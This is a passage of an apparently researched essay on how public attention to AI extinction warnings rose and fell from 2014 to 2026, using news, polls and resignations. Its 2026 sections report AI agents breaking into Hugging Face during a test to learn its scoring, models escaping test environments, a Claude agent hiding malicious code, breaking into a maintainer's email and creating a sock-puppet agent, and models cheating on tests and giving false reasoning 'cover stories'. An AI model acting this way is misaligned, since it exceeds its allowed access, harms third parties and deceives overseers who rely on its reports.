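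This was a good reason to think superintelligence was distant, but AI had been just as narrow in 2014, when the alarm began, so narrowness alone cannot explain why public attention moved. Progress did not slow either. In a well-known test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016.

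AlphaGo revived the alarm for some people. Metz reported that many researchers, including the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI, saw the kind of learning behind it as a path to superintelligence. The AAAI cited AlphaGo as a narrow success that had given the public a false impression. Because experts interpreted the result in opposite ways, editors had no clear reason to print more or fewer warnings.

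The narrowness of AI is better at explaining why people could comfortably put the warnings aside once something else came up. It also implies the alarm should return if a single system began to do many different things, which some researchers had told the White House to watch for.

### Did people get bored?

Erik Sofge of Popular Science thought in January 2015 that readers were bound to tire of the same shrill headlines quoting the same two men. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), the economist Anthony Downs had argued that public interest in a problem rises and fades in an "issue-attention cycle", which depends less on how bad the problem is than on how the public and the media react to it. The table compares his five stages with the warnings about superintelligence.

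| Stage | What Downs expected | What happened with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the problem is public | Some experts are alarmed, but few others notice | Good, Vinge and a few institutes gave warnings before 2014 |
| Alarmed discovery | A dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution | Famous people raised the alarm, but no event caused it |
| Realising the cost | People learn that a solution would require money and sacrifice | No government asked anyone to give anything up |
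| Gradual decline | People feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and another problem takes over | Present harms drew more attention, but warnings may not have fallen before 2019 |
| After the problem | Interest returns now and then, and new institutions survive | Research institutes, grants and laboratories survived |

The beginning and end of Downs's cycle fit, but the middle, which contains his explanation, does not. Downs thought interest fades because people discover what they would have to give up for a solution. The public never reached that point with superintelligence, since Musk's demand that regulators make companies pause was never met.

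Downs also thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and was not exciting in itself. False arrests and biased scores meet these conditions quite well. Superintelligence was not yet hurting anyone, and it was exciting enough for newspapers to illustrate it with film stills. By Downs's criteria, public attention was more likely to fade from present harms than from superintelligence.

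Downs's account of what remains after public attention fades has better support. He relied on his own impressions, so Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. In a group of areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. They counted government bodies rather than news stories, but the same thing seems to have happened with AI, since far more people were working on its control in 2018 than in 2013.

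The events of summer 2017 are strong evidence that public attention did not move simply because people got bored. Musk told the governors about robots killing people in the street, and newspapers around the world then printed the false story that Facebook had panicked over its chatbots. Editors evidently still thought readers wanted stories about machines out of control, more than two years after Sofge had predicted that the public would tire of them.

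The loss of the best-known speakers came later. Hawking was still warning in October 2016 that AI would be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. He died on 14 March 2018, three days before the Cambridge Analytica story broke, so the effects of his death and the scandal cannot be separated by date. His last book, published in October 2018, repeated the warning.

By June 2018, Musk had become what Metz called an "imperfect messenger", since he sold cars that partly drove themselves. His reputation suffered further that summer when he insulted a caver who had helped rescue a group of boys in Thailand, and again in September when he agreed to pay $20 million to settle a charge that he had misled Tesla's investors. That month he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down, that nobody had listened and that he had grown more fatalistic.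 These events came too late to explain anything before 2018, but they could well have reduced the number of warnings afterwards, when no one of similar fame took over.

### From newspapers to laboratories

Meanwhile, some of the people who feared superintelligence had found responses other than warning about it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later, when Musk sued Altman. It shows Altman concluding from the rivalry Vinge had described in 1993 that if nobody could stop the race, a careful person should enter it.

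OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges, a hundred times Musk's grant for safety research. Metz described its aim as creating superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. OpenAI's own, gentler announcement said the goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without the need to make money. It acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly, but, unlike Altman ten months earlier, it did not mention extinction.

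OpenAI's and Bostrom's 2016 submissions to the White House show the same change of tone. Ian Goodfellow, writing for OpenAI, said that "over the very long term" it would be important for AI systems to understand their users' values. Bostrom listed four "shovel ready" research topics, one of which restated the fear from his book as a project a graduate student could take on: how to make sure that a learning program has no incentive to resist interruption.

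*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that summer by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, went furthest in this direction. It discusses faults such as a cleaning robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward. Amodei said in an interview that these problems matter for both present and future systems, so researchers did not need to distinguish between the two. Google's research division X endorsed the paper's topics in its comments to the White House. It would have been much less likely to endorse a paper about human extinction.

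Researchers had good reasons to avoid alarming the public. They had long feared that talk of human-level machines would damage their reputations, and nobody could make AI safer without their help. The Future of Life Institute held its Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings in private, and Popular Science reported Bart Selman's view that the institute's open letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research to itself, in case publishing it helped others build dangerous systems sooner.

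These statements show that some people wanted less sensational coverage, but not that they agreed to stop warning the public. MIRI's policy concerned technical results. Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, a popular book about superintelligence, in 2017, and Musk, who had paid for much of the research, kept making headlines. The move to laboratories began early enough to affect coverage after 2015, but its effect would have been most noticeable after 2018, when Hawking had died, Musk had become discouraged and most of the others were writing for specialists.

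### Which explanations fit the dates?

| Explanation | When it could have begun to work | What it fits best | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AI business | About 2015 | The warnings' falling share after 2015 | Article counts support it |
| Victims and documents | May 2016, and strongly from March 2018 | The jump in ethics coverage in 2018 | Dates and article counts support it |
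| Critics | June 2016 | Preparation for the coverage of 2018 | Inference |
| Governments | October 2016 | Continued attention to present harms after 2018 | Inference, apart from their own documents |
| Boredom | 2015 | Nothing clearly | The stories of 2017 count against it |
| Loss of speakers | March 2018 | A possible fall in warnings after 2018 | Inference |
| Narrow AI | No clear beginning | People's readiness to put the warnings aside | Inference |
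| Move into laboratories | 2015 | A possible fall in warnings after 2018 | Inference, apart from statements about single events |

Most of these explanations can be true together, and some depend on each other. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS documented victims in Florida and gave the critics a stronger case to take to Washington. Crawford, one of those critics, used its findings, then helped to organise the workshops behind the White House report.

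Business growth and the scandals explain the changes that scholars measured. Explanations based on the speakers and the laboratories are plausible, but they explain a drop in warnings that may not have happened. Giving them more weight would first require counting the warnings published between 2019 and 2022.

### Attempts to reconcile the two camps

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, thought the quarrel was unnecessary. Six days before the White House report, he argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some actions would reduce both present and distant dangers (Baum, 2016). He developed the idea in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), where he called the camps "presentists" and "futurists".

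Baum traced part of the disagreement to ethics. Many futurists start from the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones, as Bostrom did in his calculation about digital minds. Baum found it ironic that the belief in equality that leads people to oppose racial bias can also lead a futurist to treat a biased risk score as a minor issue.

He proposed instead to distinguish people who build AI for its intellectual interest from people who care how it affects society. Presentists and futurists could both join the second group. They could encourage researchers to feel responsible for the effects of their work, study faults that occur in both simple and advanced systems, and bring technical experts into government. An official who learned about AI by regulating self-driving cars would be better prepared to deal with more dangerous systems.

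Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Cambridge, also called the divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019). They argued that people who fear superintelligence should care about today's policies and habits of cooperation, because these could shape what happens much later. They also argued that people working on privacy or bias could learn from the futurists' forecasting and plans for unlikely events.

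Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused confusion because they mixed up several questions: how advanced a system is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. The answers can vary independently. For example, a researcher studying how existing software could slowly make a society more unequal over fifty years would belong to neither camp, because the technology is near-term but the effect is long-term.

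These proposals work best for problems that both sides share, such as a system that pursues its assigned goal too literally. They help less when the two sides need different work and money or a minister's time is limited. Checking whether COMPAS treats black and white defendants alike does little to keep a superintelligence under control. A proof that a machine will not resist being switched off would not have helped Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested because of a false facial recognition match.

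Baum also advised futurists that it would often be better to emphasise present AI, since researchers and politicians were more interested in it. This was sensible advice for winning allies, but futurists who followed it would have talked less about superintelligence in public, whatever they believed about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly recommends that campaigners talk about concrete harms, because direct warnings of extinction will not build the public movement they need.

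## What brought the alarm back after 2022?

Before 2022 people could easily set the warnings aside, because each AI system did only one kind of task. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could draft a letter, explain a tax form and write working computer code. GPT-4, a more capable model, followed in March 2023. By the end of May the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement that named human extinction as a risk of AI.

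### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the mild open letter of 2015, issued a more demanding one in 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March, called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they refused. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit.

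The signers raised both present harms and the older fear. They asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda and take over every job, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". They cited Bostrom's book and a paper on the dangers of language models by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, those four objected that the letter ignored the harm companies were already doing.

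By 29 March the letter had more than 1,100 signers, and Fortune (2023) named Musk and Wozniak among them. Wozniak had said in 2015 that he was over his fear, and Musk had registered a new AI company earlier that month. Some of the names were false. The letter had leaked early and people had maliciously added other people's names, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute also answered the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It suggested a limit on the computation used to train a model. No leading laboratory adopted the pause that the letter called for.

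Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of this software, left Google at the start of May. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", the German broadcaster DW reported. The newspaper implied that he had left to criticise Google. Hinton replied on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company (reprinted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*).

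Hinton compared AI with what it had been five years earlier and projected the difference forwards. Rodney Brooks had criticised this kind of inference with his example of the iPod's memory. But Hinton's warning was better evidence than another one from Musk, because Hinton had signed the 2015 letter without sharing Musk's fear and now doubted the value of his own life's work.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signers, along with Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. LeCun worked for Meta, the renamed parent company of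 Facebook.

Reporters had added extinction to their coverage of the 2015 letter, which did not mention it, but the 2023 statement itself named the risk. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of the year's "AI panic", quotes the New York Times headline as "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", which is close to what the signers had endorsed. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone who put the risk at 1% could honestly sign it. As in the first wave, the warnings came from people with shared connections. Techdirt also reported that more than 90% of the centre's money came from Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's research programme in 2015.

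In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked as codebreakers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The countries listed "unintended issues of control" among the causes. Seven years earlier the White House had concluded that such concerns should have little effect on policy. The declaration did not mention extinction. One reader noted this and graded the wording "maybe B+" in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on a forum popular with people who worry about existential risk.

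### The turn to growth

Governments' interest in loss of control lasted little more than a year. The Techdirt article *2024* argued that the alarm had gone too far and caused a backlash, and gave SB 1047, a California bill, as one of two cautionary examples. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

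The summits that began at Bletchley reached Paris in February 2025. The hosts had replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action". The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

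Kate Crawford had also complained of "hand-wringing" in 2016. She wanted governments to deal with biased software first, whereas Vance argued against heavy regulation of AI in general. People who otherwise disagreed had thus both called superintelligence a distraction, and in 2025 those who wanted fewer rules were in power.

Reporters meanwhile had new victims to write about. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his suicide, which he had discussed with ChatGPT. As with COMPAS, reporters could name the people involved and read the documents, which here were the conversations themselves. Jobs and data centres also made news. By early 2026 opposition to data centres had become a political force. *Why did this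 AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in three months.

AI systems improved quickly throughout this period, so better machines alone cannot explain when the alarm gets attention. Warnings from inside the laboratories did not revive the alarm either. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company after disputes about safety. Jan Leike, who had led safety work there, resigned the same week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

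People who feared superintelligence kept publishing. In spring 2025 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become better than people at virtually every task within two years. Vance said in May that he had read it. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) contrasted the scenario with a paper that called AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet.

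That September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argued that engineers do not write goals into a modern AI system. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on its training examples, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. A superintelligence might therefore pass every test and still have goals its developers did not intend. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

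### Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. Within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had also escaped from test environments and entered real computer systems. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that both companies paused some of their tests. At the end of July more than a thousand employees asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. In August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

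On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

Coxon's seven posts are mostly about people and contain very little about how a machine would escape control. He wrote that those building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon objected to a private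 company taking that gamble on everyone's behalf. He was optimistic about agreements between American laboratories, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Several of Coxon's colleagues confirmed these claims. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes his admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two more of the company's safety researchers backed Coxon's account.

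Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he published no calculation to support it. It is high even for his profession, since the median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 gave 5% for the next hundred years. He also called the danger from current models "low", which The Straits Times reported, though many others left it out.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), compared the two men's texts and found that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all publicly endorsed Amodei's essay.

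Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argued for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", and the Democrat Chris Murphy spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence, arranged a briefing for colleagues. President Trump said he was not concerned about extinction but worried about losing the AI race. He later called the fears a hoax, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

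The press treated the warning as serious news. Vox called it "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". The Guardian asked Stuart Russell for his view, but also Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought Terminator scenarios distracted from real issues. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." In 2015 Erik Sofge had complained that reporters quoted Hawking and Musk but did not call any AI researchers. By October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball had nearly the opposite complaint, that reporters assumed AI researchers must know best.

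### Why did this one spread?

Coxon was a junior researcher who had been at Anthropic for only a few months. More senior people had given much the same warning, but far fewer people noticed.

| Resignation | Views on X |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | 142 million by 10 September, 169 million by 13 September |

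Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public was already angry about data centres. People who dislike paying more for electricity have no special reason to fear extinction, but they do have a reason to share a post calling AI companies irresponsible. This explanation fits the dates fairly well, because opinion was only just turning against data centres when Sharma resigned. The summer's break-ins fit the dates better, because they happened between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. They also concerned machines out of control.

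Lichtenberg also considers what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade": people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it to others. A cascade can start by chance and spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 169 million views do not make Coxon more credible than Leike.

According to paddo, Coxon's thread spread because his colleagues confirmed it. But Hubinger replied within about a day, so nobody can separate the effect of his reply from that of the thread. Amodei's agreement came too late to matter much, since the thread had reached 84% of its 13 September total three days before. Eighteen minutes before Coxon posted, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive that quoted him, and accounts that campaign on AI policy shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. This involved some planning,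 which may have helped the thread spread at first, though most people who resign with a message try to get it into a newspaper.

### November 2026

Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in the second week of November, in a series that Hinton hosts. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

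That week Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026) the same week, he gave a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if there were no slowdown. Together the two figures imply that such a machine, if built, would take over in roughly three cases out of ten. He thought no single method now in use had better than even odds of keeping it under control.

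Christiano had helped invent the method that made chatbots polite, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. But the model learns to produce whatever scores well, which is not always what helps. Christiano gave an example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude, which *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) described. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to help with its task. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for the change.

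In his later lectures, Christiano described how people might lose the ability to intervene. A machine resisting a government could recruit human allies and spread confusion, so that someone in the street could not tell whether the AI or the government was to blame. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said AI systems sometimes recognise a test and behave accordingly. If so, good test results are weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

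On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised another statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges. Its main example is Anthropic's decision in February to drop a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks. The company had argued that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful rivals.

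The signers included Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and Huw Price, a founder of the Cambridge centre, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, remarked that they rarely agree on anything about AI. They could sign without agreeing about extinction. Someone who only feared that Anthropic would become too powerful could sign, much as people untroubled by superintelligence could sign the letter of 2015. The list passed 1,000 names within a week. Investors seemed unmoved and bought more than $81 billion worth, a record for a first sale of shares, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

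Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* relied on more than two dozen sources, who said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. The sources gave two technical reasons. Training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model also gets better at cheating on them. Researchers also used to catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before acting, but the newest models wrote out less of it and sometimes gave a false "cover story".

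Some sources said these problems could be fixed, and others said the companies should stop training new models. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe."

Axios headed the article "models too powerful to ever release", although the sources who expected a solution had not said "ever". TMZ, which mostly covers celebrities, kept the word in its headline, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026). By the afternoon, Raw Story had published *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026). Editors were still making warnings sound stronger, as they had in 2015. But Raw Story's picture showed people with placards at a march against AI extinction, while earlier articles would probably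 have used a Terminator.

### What had changed since 2014

| | 2014 and 2015 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | A physicist, a philosopher and technology executives, with a few AI researchers | Researchers at the leading AI companies, their chief executives and pioneers of the field |
| How near the danger was | From five years to no date at all | Within a decade (Hubinger), by 2030 (Coxon) or within three years (Christiano) |
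| Evidence | An argument, with small examples such as Eurisko | Break-ins, deception in tests and accounts of unreleased models |
| What they asked for | Mostly research | A slower pace, a temporary ban or an immediate stop to some work |

One of the best objections to the first wave no longer holds, because different people are now raising the alarm. In 2018 Oren Etzioni could say that the worried people were philosophers and writers, but that is not true of Hubinger or Christiano. Their views are still not independent of each other, because they work in a small field, have read the same books and in some cases have shared an employer.

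Most of the new dates are also near enough to check. Unlike Musk in 2014, Christiano defined what he was predicting and gave odds for each period, so by November 2029 everyone should know whether a takeover has happened. But a single outcome can't show that "a coin flip" was the right estimate, and if nothing happens by then, he could fairly answer that his odds allowed for that.

The evidence has improved most. In 2014 Bostrom had only reasoning to support the claim that a machine would work against people who got in its way. The agent on GitHub did so, though nobody had given it a wish to survive or a dislike of people. It resisted a stranger's objection to its code, which falls short of resisting its own developers when they try to switch it off, and a government institute found out what it had done. The self-improvement in Good's argument had also begun by 2026, at least in the broad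 sense that AI systems did much of the work on their successors.

Some of the evidence is as hard to check as what Musk told the American governors in 2017. Axios points out that the laboratories see new models weeks before the public does, so they often warn about progress that nobody else can observe. This is a good reason both to take their staff seriously and to let outsiders examine the models.

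Requests grew along with the evidence, but the obstacle was still the rivalry that Vinge and Musk had described and that Coxon had now seen from the inside. Christiano's proposal shows how competition complicates even a pause. He wanted laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China might steal a superintelligence, and then the American companies could not slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

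### Is doom the industry's own story?

In October 2016, after Hawking had repeated his warning at Cambridge, The Conversation published an article that attributed the fear to science fiction and "industry-fuelled hype". It argued that technology executives find predictions of doom flattering because they can imagine that they will decide humanity's future, and that such predictions attract generous funding for researchers. It described the real dangers as economic and social.

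The article also described how AI might end humanity through incompetence. In its example, a computer in charge of America's nuclear weapons mistakes a reactor accident for a Soviet attack. The president orders it to stand down, but it takes his shaky voice as a sign of coercion and launches the missiles. The example was meant to show that the danger is not an evil machine, a point Hawking had also made. But it also illustrates loss of control fairly well, because the machine misjudges its situation and rejects correction.

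The charge that such warnings were hype became more pointed once there were products to sell. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* appeared soon after the pause letter. The Markup's *Apocalypse Not* (2024) said that Altman had a "vested interest in making his tech sound Really Powerful". Critics argue that saying software might destroy the world makes it sound very valuable, and that talk of the distant future draws attention away from what the software does today. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the sociologist Alex Hanna complained that a speaker had cited Hinton and Bengio and concentrated on "doomerism", mentioning data centres and labour only in passing.

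Ball gave the fullest recent version in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026. He argued that the industry had imposed the story, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and that executives had cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. He did not accuse the executives of lying, because he thought they had come to believe it themselves. He considered it a mistake to argue about whether the right figure was 10%, and wanted people to ask instead who had chosen the question.

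History is evidence against part of the claim that AI companies promote this fear for their own benefit. Good, Vinge and Bostrom argued that self-improving machines could overcome humanity when they had no AI products to sell. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they already believed that argument, so the fear helped create the industry before any company could use it.

Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to paddo, he left Anthropic before his first shares vested, ten weeks before the company was worth $1.5 trillion. He also reported that executives were more frightened in private than in public. If the warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect the reverse. His report is useful evidence, but he is one of the people whose honesty is in question.

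It is also unclear whether warnings of doom help AI companies commercially. According to Axios, the laboratories were "in full panic" in September because the public disliked AI, and politicians of both parties were talking about restrictions. But Anthropic's record share sale came after two months of such publicity, so the warnings evidently did not put investors off.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute responded to accusations of hype. It conceded that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people, but argued that the consequences were serious enough to prepare for anyway. It also denied neglecting present harms, citing its work on the EU's AI Act and on autonomous weapons.

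The MisAnthropic Statement agrees with half of Ball's case, that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, but many of its signers think the danger is real. Both can be true, since a company can profit from a true warning. A motive to exaggerate matters most when readers have only the speaker's word, as with Hubinger's 10% or the anonymous accounts of unreleased models. It matters much less for the break-in at Hugging Face, where another company was the victim and METR investigated what the agents had done.

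## What did the public believe, and did talk of extinction distract it from present harms?

About half of American adults thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned. Trust in AI leaders can't explain why so many people thought the warnings were sincere, since 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

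People can believe that a speaker is sincere without sharing the speaker's fear. Pollsters have asked about the fear itself since 2015, but they have rarely repeated a question's wording. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Monmouth University, in New Jersey, twice asked American adults how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In April 2015, four months after Hawking's BBC interview, it telephoned about 1,000 adults, and 44% were very or somewhat worried. In January 2023 it asked 805 adults, and the figure was 55%. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points, so the rise of 11 points is probably real.

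The timing of Monmouth's two polls suggests that the public doesn't simply repeat the warnings it reads. The first poll came at the height of the first wave of warnings. The second came two months before the pause letter, when few famous people were talking about extinction but ChatGPT, then two months old, was everywhere in the news. People may have been reacting to the software or to the amount of AI news. Two polls also aren't enough to tell whether worry rose steadily between them or fell after 2018 and then recovered.

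Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They asked what would follow if machines outperformed a typical person at almost every economically useful task. Twelve percent chose "extremely bad", an answer for which the survey gave human extinction as an example.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked people to rate 13 problems that AI might cause, by how likely each was to affect many people within ten years and how important it was for governments and companies to manage it. Surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and the privacy of personal data ranked highest. The Cambridge Analytica story had broken three months earlier, so the ranking looks like the agenda-setting effect of heavy coverage. But the ten-year limit also counted against superintelligence, because most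 people who feared it in 2018 expected it to take longer than that.

A better series of polls begins in 2023. On 3 April, less than two weeks after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, the total was 43%. It fell to 36% of 1,110 adults in a YouGov poll taken between 27 November and 3 December 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov then found that concern had risen again after March 2025.

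In this series, public concern followed the alarm quite closely. It was high in the spring when the letters were published, fell while governments turned their attention to economic growth, and rose again in 2025. AI systems improved throughout, so their ability alone doesn't explain the dip. The order of the questions may have raised the first figure, because YouGov had already asked two others, including one about the pause letter. The drop from 43% to 36% is too large to be due to chance.

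In the 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. They were rating their own knowledge, though, and people who worry about a subject tend to read about it.

### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

In 2023, fear that AI could end humanity was about as common on the left as on the right. A poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

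President Trump's position is the obvious explanation. He dismissed the fears and wanted to beat China, and people often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already support. If so, conservatives heard the same news as liberals, but their loyalty to him cancelled its effect. Liberals may also have come to distrust the AI companies, which could have made it easier for them to believe that the companies' products will kill people. YouGov's figures fit both explanations.

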